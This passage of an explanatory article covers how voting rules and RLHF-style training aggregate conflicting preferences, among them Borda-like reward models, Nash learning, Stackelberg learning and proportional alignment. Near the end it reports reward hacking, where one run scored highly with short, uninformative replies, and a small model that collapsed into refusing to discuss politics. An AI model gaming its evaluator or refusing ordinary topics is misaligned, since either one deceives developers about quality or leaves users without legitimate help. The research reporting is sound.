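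Multiplying all of voter 1's stakes by ten would not change her votes, because they depend only on the ratio between her stakes. Credits therefore work even when the voters have no shared scale. But giving everyone the same number of credits is a decision about how to compare people, since a person who cares mildly about everything gets as much influence as one who cares passionately. If there is a shared scale, quadratic voting picks the option with the higher total stakes only when the voters' overall levels of concern are similar.

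The formula also assumes that every vote has the same chance of mattering, which is not generally true. Casella and Macé note that no one has rigorously analyzed the method for several decisions at once, but argue that it could still work well if voters ignore differences in that chance.

In the original version, people buy votes on a single decision with money. In a laboratory study by Goeree and Zhang (2017), this method led to higher payoffs than majority voting, and 90% of groups chose it after trying both. Outside the laboratory, a rich person will usually pay more than a poor one who feels just as strongly, and so will have more influence. Credits avoid this problem because they can only be spent on votes.

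### Bluffing, collusion and control of the agenda

Unlike exaggerating on the ballot, misleading people beforehand doesn't use up any votes. In the storable-votes example, suppose voter 1 says that she will cast both her votes against B. To protect B, voters 2 and 3 cast three votes for it and one against A. Voter 1 then casts both her votes for A, and both proposals pass. If voters 2 and 3 had known her real plan, they could have cast three votes against A and one for B, and her payoff would have been −1 instead of 4.

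If all three voters know one another's stakes, then however the votes are placed, at least one voter could do better by placing hers differently. Even when each voter backs the issue that matters most to her, voter 2 would gain by moving both her votes to A and forcing a tie there. The usual theory of storable votes assumes that stakes are private, which makes such moves harder to plan.

Quadratic voting gives allies an extra reason to collude, because two people can split votes on an issue and spend fewer credits than one person casting them all. Casella and Macé imagine two voters who agree on two issues but have different priorities. Each would spend 4 credits to cast two votes on her own favourite. If each instead casts one vote on each issue, the issues get the same support, but each voter spends only 2 credits. This is a kind of vote trade, and it depends on each voter trusting the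 other to keep the deal. Storable votes offer no such saving, because two votes take two from the voters' combined budget whoever casts them.

Whoever controls the agenda can also influence how people spend their budgets. In the quadratic example, suppose a chairman who wants A to fail adds a third question that matters only to voter 1, with a stake of 20. If voter 1's budget is still 100 credits, she now casts only 2.4 votes for A, and it fails because the other two still cast 4.9 against it between them. With storable votes, a chairman may try to order the questions so that people use up their votes early, though they may anticipate this. In two models that Casella studied in 2012, the person who set the agenda gained from it without harming the others much.

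### How the methods compare

Casella and Macé conclude that neither trading votes for votes nor selling them for money reliably improves on majority voting. But they expect "a modest but reliable improvement over majority rule" from letting people move their own votes between issues.

Casella and Sanchez (2021) tested both methods in a survey of about 600 Californians, using four propositions planned for the state's 2016 ballot. One group had four ordinary votes and a bonus vote. The other used a simplified quadratic scheme in which each person chose among four votes of weight 1, three of 1.2, two of 1.5 or one of 2. Participants also divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. Casella and Sanchez then resampled the answers to simulate 10,000 elections under each method.

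The minority side won at least one proposition in 30% to 40% of the simulations. Depending on the assumptions, storable votes and quadratic voting captured 80% to 99% of the possible gain over random decisions. They consistently did better than majority voting, which captured 72% to 95%. Quadratic voting captured more of the gain than storable votes, but it also let the minority win more often when the majority had more at stake. Majority voting did well enough that Casella and Macé leave open whether the improvement justifies replacing a rule that voters already understand and accept.

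## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

Developers who train language models also have to combine conflicting preferences, but the people who supply those preferences never meet to vote or trade. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer pays many annotators to judge a model's answers, usually by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a function that gives each response one number, to the pooled choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

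Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct judgement. If the annotators want different things, fitting the scores resolves the conflict between them and so acts as an aggregation rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that the method aggregates preferences even when the developer means to stay neutral.

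### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If response A has score *r*(A) and response B has score *r*(B), the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

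The developer then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is its old probability times e^(*βr*), rescaled so the probabilities add to one. The number *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by five to zero. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) uses the same pattern of rankings for five people choosing a favourite colour.

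The Borda count adds up each response's wins across all pairs and annotators. A has 3 + 3 = 6, B has 2 + 5 = 7, and C has 0 + 2 = 2, so B comes first. If all five annotators judge every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which give the same order.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Chance under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
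| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each response's fitted percentages add up to the same total as its actual ones, 120 for A and 140 for B, even though all three fitted chances are wrong. The totals always match at the best fit, because if a response won more often than its score implied, a higher score would fit the data better. Of any two responses, the one with the higher score also has the higher fitted total, since its fitted chance of winning is higher against any third response and above 50% against the other. Because the fitted and actual totals match, the scores rank the responses by their actual total wins.

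Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back to the mathematician Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

Choosing B is arguably reasonable, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those backed by a narrow majority. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

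The policy can turn a small lead into a large one. If the original model produces A and B equally often, training with *β* = 1 makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A, and training with *β* = 10 makes it about 21 times as likely.

### How sampling changes the winner

The count depends on which responses the annotators see. Suppose the developer samples both responses in each comparison from the language model, so common responses appear more often. B beats C 40 percentage points more often than A does. B wins 10 points less often than A does when the opponent is A or B, if we treat a response as tying with itself. B gets the higher score only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses.

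A language model can easily change that share by paraphrasing. If many paraphrases of C raise its share from 10% to 30%, B replaces A as the top-scoring response, even though no annotator has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it. The developer still has to decide what makes two responses similar.

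Leaving out some pairs can also distort the result. If the annotators never compare B with C, the scores can match both of A's 60% wins exactly. A then comes first, and B and C tie, even though everybody prefers B to C.

The reward model also depends on who labels the comparisons, and an annotator who labels twice as many has about twice the influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't give a policy that reflects society's preferences.

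### One label for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF respects majority preferences under realistic conditions. They assume exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, because a second opinion would double the cost. They prove that the fitted scores then rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduce the full majority ranking if the majority preferences form one.

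This follows from the Borda result, though it seems to contradict it. With one label per pair, a response wins either all or none of the labels in each contest, so its Borda count is the number of contests it wins. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is the *Copeland rule*, which always puts a Condorcet winner first because that option wins every contest.

The two results assume different data. The Borda theorem uses the share of the whole population that prefers each response, which amounts to having unlimited labels for every pair. In Xiao and colleagues' theorem, only one person labels each pair, so the "majority" is that person's choice. Both theorems assume that each response can have any score, regardless of the other responses' scores.

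Suppose, for example, that for each pair the developer asks one of the five annotators above, chosen at random. B beats both A and C 40% of the time, and A beats both B and C 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score. A, the population's Condorcet winner, therefore comes first only 36% of the time, even though the fit respects the labels perfectly.

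Xiao and colleagues also quote a procedure in which labellers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which produces 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks them all, a reward model fitted to that prompt alone just reproduces her ranking. But a reward model is fitted to many prompts at once. When different people judge similar choices across many prompts, the model probably reflects the overall split of opinion and so ranks responses roughly as the Borda count would.

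Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it depends on a limited budget. They recommend that developers who can afford several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The result is then guaranteed to follow the Copeland rule, so A would win in the example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes, so the Borda result doesn't describe all RLHF.

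### What a split vote hides

Standard fitting uses the size of the majority on each pair, which a majority vote discards. But the size of the majority is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. A 60–40 split might mean that everyone finds two responses nearly equal and chooses inconsistently, or that two groups firmly disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for differences like these that affect people's choices but are missing from the data.

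Suppose each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with her own scores, and all the scores are on the same scale. In one population, everyone values A and B equally. In another, a fifth of the people prefer A by 5 points and the rest prefer B by half a point. Both populations choose A about half the time, so a reward model fitted to either one gives A and B equal scores. Yet in the second population, A is better by 0.6 points on average. Adding annotators would not reveal this difference, because the two populations produce the same choices.

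Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues on how far average satisfaction can fall as a result. The bound applies when each annotator's value for a response lies between 0 and 1, and *η* measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. In the worst case, the best response is at least about *η* times as good, on average, as the one with the highest fitted score. No rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about *η*/2, so some of the loss comes from the data, not the Borda count.

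If each annotator makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. With a second comparison from each annotator, a developer can in principle work out which kinds of people the population contains, though the proofs require extra assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

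### How often majorities cycle

When majorities cycle among three responses, no set of scores can order every pair the way the majority does. If each majority is two thirds, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the formula gives 50% for every pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with at least three annotators, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator ranks all the responses independently of the other annotators. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. The result also holds under the more general Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and an annotator ranks from the top down, picking each time from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. These weights must stay within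 fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

This result shows less about lasting disagreement than it may seem to. In the Luce model, if two responses have weights of 3 and 2, each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the first. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of each response's weight as its score, so a reward model can describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel doesn't represent the population exactly, and because the weights stay within fixed limits and so get closer together as the number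 of responses grows.

The theorem holds the number of annotators fixed, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as showing that cycles become certain as the pool of annotators grows. With a fixed set of responses whose weights all differ, adding annotators makes cycles rarer, because the majority preferences come to match the order of the weights. Cycles persist however many people take part only if the population has real blocs of opinion, like the three equal blocs in the first section.

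A cycle also matters less if it occurs among poor responses that the policy will rarely produce. Whether a Condorcet winner exists matters more for the policy. Liu and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, *n*, grows, but much more slowly. With three annotators, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

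There is little evidence on how often real annotators' preferences produce a cycle. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce one, but nothing suggests that real populations are spread evenly over those possibilities. Dong and colleagues used real data on jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, but they measured how badly one set of scores fits people's preferences, not how often cycles occur. The fit can be poor without any cycle, as with the five annotators above.

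Their study does show how coarse descriptions of responses can hide cycles. A reward model works from a numerical description of each response, so if the description is too coarse to tell two responses apart, the model must give them the same score. A more detailed description removes this problem, but it also reveals differences between responses, and majority preferences based on those differences may cycle. In the experiments, adding detail reduced the error from coarse descriptions but increased the error from conflicting preferences. The total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail.

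If each description adds to the previous one, as Dong and colleagues assume in their theory, extra detail can't worsen the best possible fit, because any scores available with less detail remain available with more. When an intermediate level of detail gives the best results, there must be another cause, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the scores.

### When the scores contradict everyone

If each response can have any score, the Borda count at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that A scores higher than B when everybody prefers A to B. Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that unanimity can then fail.

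A constructed example shows how. Annotators judge answers by accuracy and brevity and like both. For 60% of them, a unit of accuracy is worth three units of brevity, and for the other 40% it is the reverse. They compare two pairs of answers:

- In one pair, the first answer is 2 units more accurate and 1 unit less brief.
- In the other pair, the first answer is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units less brief.

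In both pairs, 60% prefer the first answer, so its fitted reward should be about 0.405 higher than the second's. If the reward model gives accuracy a weight of *a* and brevity a weight of *b*, then 2*a* − *b* = 0.405 and *a* − 2*b* = 0.405, which gives *a* = 0.135 and *b* = −0.135. The model therefore penalises brevity, although every annotator likes it, and scores the longer of two equally accurate answers higher.

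The annotators may not be able to correct this by comparing such a pair directly. If the answers differ by only 0.05 units of brevity, and the pair gets as many labels as each of the others, the fitted model still ranks the longer answer first, because such a small difference has too little effect on the weights.

Any single annotator's weights would have respected unanimity here, so the fault comes from how the model combines the annotators' preferences. Ge and colleagues proved that such failures are possible even when the annotators compare every pair. Their result covers a broad family of *losses*, the measures of error that training tries to reduce, including the Bradley–Terry loss and others whose penalty grows at least as fast as the error. They also showed that these methods can fail to reproduce the majority ranking when one exists.

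To avoid both failures, Ge and colleagues proposed a rule based on Copeland's. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing responses with many majority wins, and never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. But it requires a series of yes-or-no checks on which rankings are possible, while neural network training relies on small, gradual adjustments.

### New losses and what they give up

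In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) looked for a remedy that keeps ordinary training. The "voters" in their model are a few principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, and each principle's vote goes to the response that better satisfies it. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy found that suitable weights on the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss can restore both unanimity and the majority ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that the paper also found unanimity failures in reward models more flexible than the weighted sum used above.

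*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead introduces smooth losses meant to imitate established voting rules, including the Copeland rule and the *Kemeny rule*, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the five annotators, the ranking A B C contradicts four comparisons, B A C contradicts five and B C A contradicts six, so the Kemeny rule chooses A B C.

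Their main theorem about the Copeland loss covers one pair of responses at a time. It shows that the loss favours the response the majority prefers, but the Bradley–Terry loss also does this when there is only one pair. The difficulty arises when many pairs have to share one set of scores. There, the Copeland loss seems to behave like the Kemeny rule. In its sharpest form, it penalises a ranking in proportion to the size of each majority the ranking contradicts, whereas the Copeland rule ignores the size. The experiments use synthetic preferences, so they don't show how either loss would work with real annotators.

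Most of this theory leaves out the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the original model. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda count still fails key axioms when this penalty is added. The penalty does improve the properties of maximal lotteries, which choose a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative has an expected majority over the lottery.

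Following majorities more closely can also mean choosing an option that more people rank last. In the example, switching from Borda to Copeland replaces B, which nobody ranks last, with A, which two of the five people rank last.

### The case for a single reward model

A single score is easy to use. Ranking 100 candidate responses requires only 100 scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. The scores also cannot form a cycle, so training always has a clear direction.

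The scores also extend to cases nobody has labelled. A voting rule only has to rank the candidates on the ballot, but a language model can produce endlessly many responses. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue that differences between voting and RLHF affect how established results about voting apply to RLHF. A model that links responses through shared features can violate unanimity, as the example of accuracy and brevity shows, but without shared features it could not score a new response.

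The strongest defence is that the choice of rule often makes no difference. If the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and pairwise majority votes all give the same ranking. Halpern and colleagues say that reward models have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and one would expect the rules to give the same ranking on those tasks.

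How much agreement this takes depends on the number of responses. In the example with A, B and C, the Borda count also chooses A once more than two thirds of the annotators rank the responses A B C and the rest rank them B C A. With ten responses, if everyone who ranks A first ranks B second and everyone else ranks B first and A last, A gets the highest score only when more than 90% of annotators rank it first.

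## Training on pairwise preferences when majorities cycle

Since a reward model cannot represent a majority cycle, a developer can instead keep the result of every pairwise comparison and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Suppose annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Share of annotators | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

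If 65% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, the majorities form a cycle, with margins of 30, 50 and 20 points. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, a reward model gives the highest score to B, the Borda winner. Strong training then makes the language model answer B nearly every time, although 65% of the annotators prefer A to B.

### A lottery that no response beats

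Majority preferences can be turned into a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins the majority margin of her response over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, an opponent can beat any player who always chooses the same response, so a good player has to choose at random.

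A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that a player can use without losing on average, whatever the other player does. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a *Nash equilibrium*. Halpern and colleagues note that a theorem of John von Neumann's guarantees that at least one such lottery exists.

In a cycle of three responses, the probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 50% from the margin of B over C, B gets 20% from the margin of C over A, and C gets 30% from the margin of A over B. The table checks how each response does against this lottery:

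| Response | Against A (50%) | Against B (20%) | Against C (30%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.3 × −20 = −6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × −30 = −15 | 0 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.2 × −50 = −10 | 0 | 0 |

Every response ties with the lottery, so every mixture of responses ties with it too. A policy that chose the three responses equally often would do worse, because B would beat it by an average of 6.7 points.

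When there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also cites a proof by Brandl and Brandt (2020) that only maximal lotteries meet a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to random choice. Removing a response that the lottery never chooses has no effect, but removing one that it sometimes chooses can still change how likely the others are. If C is removed from the example, A's probability rises to 100% and B's falls from 20% to zero, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

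### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to write out the table of margins. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training the model to approach the equilibrium. Their method, often called NLHF, replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.

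If P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′, the goal is

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is the policy that does best against its own strongest rival. For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, this policy is a maximal lottery.

Each training step works like this:

1. The current model writes a response *y* to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes a second response *y*′ to the same prompt.
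3. The preference model estimates P(*y* ≻ *y*′), the chance that people prefer the first response.
4. Training makes *y* more likely if P(*y* ≻ *y*′) − ½ − τ log(π(*y*)/μ(*y*)) is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Here μ is the original model, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from it. In the main version, *Nash-MD*, the opponent is a blend of the current model and μ.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for one pair of responses doesn't depend on how often other responses appear. Extra paraphrases would then not change the estimates, although they can change which response wins under a reward model.

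*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested a related method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that was asked to name its favourite of three colours. The training data were 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. When three equal blocs formed a cycle, the model trained with the method named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF always named the same one. In a second test there was a Condorcet winner, which the method's model named almost every time, but the RLHF model named the Borda winner. Dropping the colour that lost to both others made the RLHF model switch to the Condorcet winner and left the other model's answer unchanged. An equal three-way split is an easy cycle to reproduce, and an uneven one would have been a harder test.

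Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2 Large, a bigger language model, to judge the summaries. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. During training, its opponent was mostly the current model with a little of the original mixed in. A model trained against the original alone won only 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. The researchers warn that this was not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because Nash-MD used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality.

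The judge's verdicts contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat a model trained purely against itself 51.1% of the time, that model beat one of the Nash-MD models 50.1% of the time, and that Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 50.1% of the time. Margins this small may be due to chance.

### Training that goes in circles

Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model to beat its previous version. If the first version always answers A, the second does best by answering C, the third by answering B, and the fourth by answering A again.

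Smaller steps don't necessarily help. If the model starts by choosing all three responses equally often, B does best against it, so training makes B more common. Then A does best, and then C. The probabilities can keep circling around 50%, 20% and 30% without settling there.

With many standard methods, the average of all the policies during training does approach the equilibrium. But the final policy may not, and using the average would mean storing and running many versions of a large model. Munos and colleagues proved that Nash-MD avoids this problem because its final policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. After *T* steps, the distance between the two is at most

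8 / (τ²(*T* + 1)),

measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

This guarantee is weak when the penalty is light. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, got their best results from Nash-MD with τ = 0.001 and 1,000 training steps. At that setting, the formula guarantees a distance below 0.1 only after about 80 million steps. A heavier penalty reduces the number of steps needed but moves the equilibrium towards the original model and away from the maximal lottery. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which is impossible in a real language model. Training may do much better than this worst case, and newer methods such as EGPO have their own guarantees for the final policy.

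### A user who asks only once

Someone who asks a question once gets a single draw from the lottery. Averaged over the population in the example, she has a 34.5% chance of getting her favourite response and the same chance of getting her least favourite. If the model always answered B, 35% of people would get their favourite and only 25% their least favourite, so the lottery is not the best policy for pleasing people who ask once. Its advantage is that, on average over its draws, no response is preferred to it by a majority, whereas 65% of people would prefer A if the model always answered B.

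Munos and colleagues defend the randomness by arguing that it reflects real disagreement and changes smoothly with the population. In a three-way cycle like the one above, moving 1% of people from one ranking to another changes each probability by at most 2 percentage points, but it can change which response has the highest fitted reward.

The lottery's probabilities stop changing smoothly when the cycle ends. If the three shares are 49%, 31% and 20%, the lottery gives A 60%, B 2% and C 38%. If another 2% of people move from the second ranking to the first, A becomes the Condorcet winner, and C's probability drops from 38% to zero.

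Pásztor and colleagues think randomness may be undesirable where users need consistent answers. In their method, *Stackelberg learning from human feedback*, a leader answers first, and a follower sees that answer before giving its own. Training favours leader answers that keep more support against the follower's best reply. In the example, A keeps 40% support against its strongest rival, B keeps 35% and C keeps 25%, so the leader always answers A and the follower replies with C. Neither has to randomise, but if the 40% and 35% groups swapped sizes, the leader would switch from A to B.

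A user who dislikes the first answer can ask the follower for another. The follower's reply to C is B, so the sequence A, C, B includes every user's favourite. Three separate draws from the lottery include a user's favourite 69% of the time on average, but a model that drew from the lottery without repeating an answer would also give all three.

### Testing the leader and follower

To create conflicting preferences, Pásztor and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities. They trained a separate reward model for each quality and treated the five models as annotators. Three models scored helpful, correct or coherent answers higher, and the other two scored simple or short ones higher. For 57% of prompts, the models' majority preferences formed a cycle among 20 sampled answers.

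The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, with each method. The simulated annotators also scored the results:

| Trained model | Preferred to the original model | Preferred to Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4% | 50.3% |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.0% | 59.4% |

The follower's lead doesn't come only from having a second attempt. When Nash-MD received the same instruction to improve its own answers, the annotators preferred the new version only 49.3% of the time, compared with about 60% for the follower.

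The follower's lead over Nash-MD disappeared in larger models. The follower beat Nash-MD 51.1% of the time when both started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 49.3% of the time at 3 billion. Nash-MD beat the leader's first answers more than 60% of the time at both sizes.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Stackelberg training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. The follower's accuracy at obeying instructions that a program can check fell from 67.5% to 61.9%. This test did not include Nash-MD, so it can't show which method works better at that size.

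Some high scores were also misleading. The small RLHF model had collapsed into repeating a refusal to discuss politics, which makes it a weak baseline. One Stackelberg run scored 85% against its original model by giving short, uninformative replies that asked for more details. This run shows that a model can exploit a preference model too. Munos and colleagues had suggested that training directly on preferences might help avoid such *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

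### When a bare majority takes everything

If 51% of people prefer A to B, the maximal lottery chooses A every time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores nearly half the population and that a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result. They propose *population-proportional alignment*, which aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first.

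Pairwise data don't show those shares directly, but they put an upper limit on each one. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it in every comparison, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest support in any comparison. In the example, the limits are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. These add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. The rule gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, so the policy here matches the shares exactly.

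| Method, without a penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs compared equally | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Usually the limits add up to more than 100%, and the rule can only approximate the shares. Suppose half the people in one population rank the responses A B C and half rank them C B A, while in a second population half rank them B A C and half C A B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations. A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second, but any rule that uses only pairwise results must treat the two alike, and this one gives each response a third in both.

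*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* takes the opposite view, that a model should return the response a majority ranks first. Proportional choice does satisfy fewer of the people who ask only once. If 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, always answering A satisfies 60% of them, while answering in proportion satisfies 52% on average. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some proportional share and always choose a Condorcet winner, so they add a setting, *β*, that moves the policy gradually towards the response with the best worst-case support, which is also the Stackelberg leader's choice.

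They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability by the share of people who ranked it first and took the lowest result, so 1 would mean perfect proportionality. RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0, and the new rule scored 0.49. But people preferred its choice to a random film only 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for RLHF and 77.1% for Nash learning.

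The language-model results were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulated preferences among ten colours and compared their rule with DPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their rule scored 0.09 for proportionality, which means at least one colour got less than a tenth of its share. DPO scored almost 0. On general prompts, their rule scored 0.14 and DPO 0.13 when groups differed over the level of expertise, and 0.50 and 0.38 when they differed over style.

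Kim and colleagues also point out that maximal lotteries can penalise a response for becoming more popular. Suppose 10% of the annotators in the example had ranked the responses C B A instead of C A B. A's margin over B would be only 10 points, and the lottery would give A 62.5%, B 25% and C 12.5%. If those annotators then came to prefer A to B, A would drop to 50% and C would rise to 30%. C is their favourite, so they would have a reason to rank A above B even if they preferred B.

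In the film test, a group could raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new rule with *β* set to 1.

### What the percentages leave out

All these methods use the same percentages, which don't measure how strongly people feel. Even if the 35% who rank B first cared a great deal and everyone else were almost indifferent, the lottery would still give B the lowest probability of the three.

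The published reply is that no rule can do much better in the worst case with the same data. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that when *η*, the measure of annotators' reliability, is large, the best response is at most about *η*/2 times as good, on average, as what a maximal lottery delivers. This matches the limit described earlier for any rule that uses one comparison per annotator.

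Even with this guarantee, the best response could be about ten times as good as the lottery if *η* is 20. More reliable annotators make the bound worse because they pick the better response even when the difference is slight, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it. The guarantee also holds when training includes the penalty, but only relative to policies that stay at least as close to the original model.

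## One AI system serving several reward functions

A separate reward function for each party shows how much that party gains or loses, which pairwise percentages do not, although the parties' rewards may not share a scale. The parties can be people, such as the hypothetical couple in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) who give their household robot conflicting orders. They can also be different aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

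Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, which earn these average rewards for two parties:

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| R | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards, the most common rules are:

- The *weighted sum* picks the policy with the highest *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂. With both weights at 1, it picks P.
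- *Max-min* picks the policy with the highest min(*r*₁, *r*₂), which is R.
- The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the policy with the highest (*r*₁ − *d*₁)(*r*₂ − *d*₂), among those that give each party at least *d*₁ and *d*₂. These two numbers are the *disagreement point*, or what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If both are 0, the rule picks Q.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of rules that connects all three. In the standard form, each rule maximises the sum over the parties of *u*^(1−α)/(1−α), where *u* is a party's gain and α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the plain sum, and a very large α gives max-min. At α = 1 the formula becomes a sum of logarithms, which is highest where the product is highest. In the example, Q wins if α is ½, 1 or 2.

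Moore and colleagues also asked people to choose the best compromise among health proposals for three groups of equal size. In one kind of choice, the groups would gain either 1, 101 and 101, or 51 each. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has a product 13 times as large. When one proposal had the larger sum and another the larger product, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The word "compromise" may have encouraged this, and people might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good.

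The rules often agree. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios when gains were limited to 1, 51 or 101, but in about 17% of scenarios when gains were random. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in two-player games, all three rules give the same outcomes in 90% of scenarios.

### Doubling one party's reward

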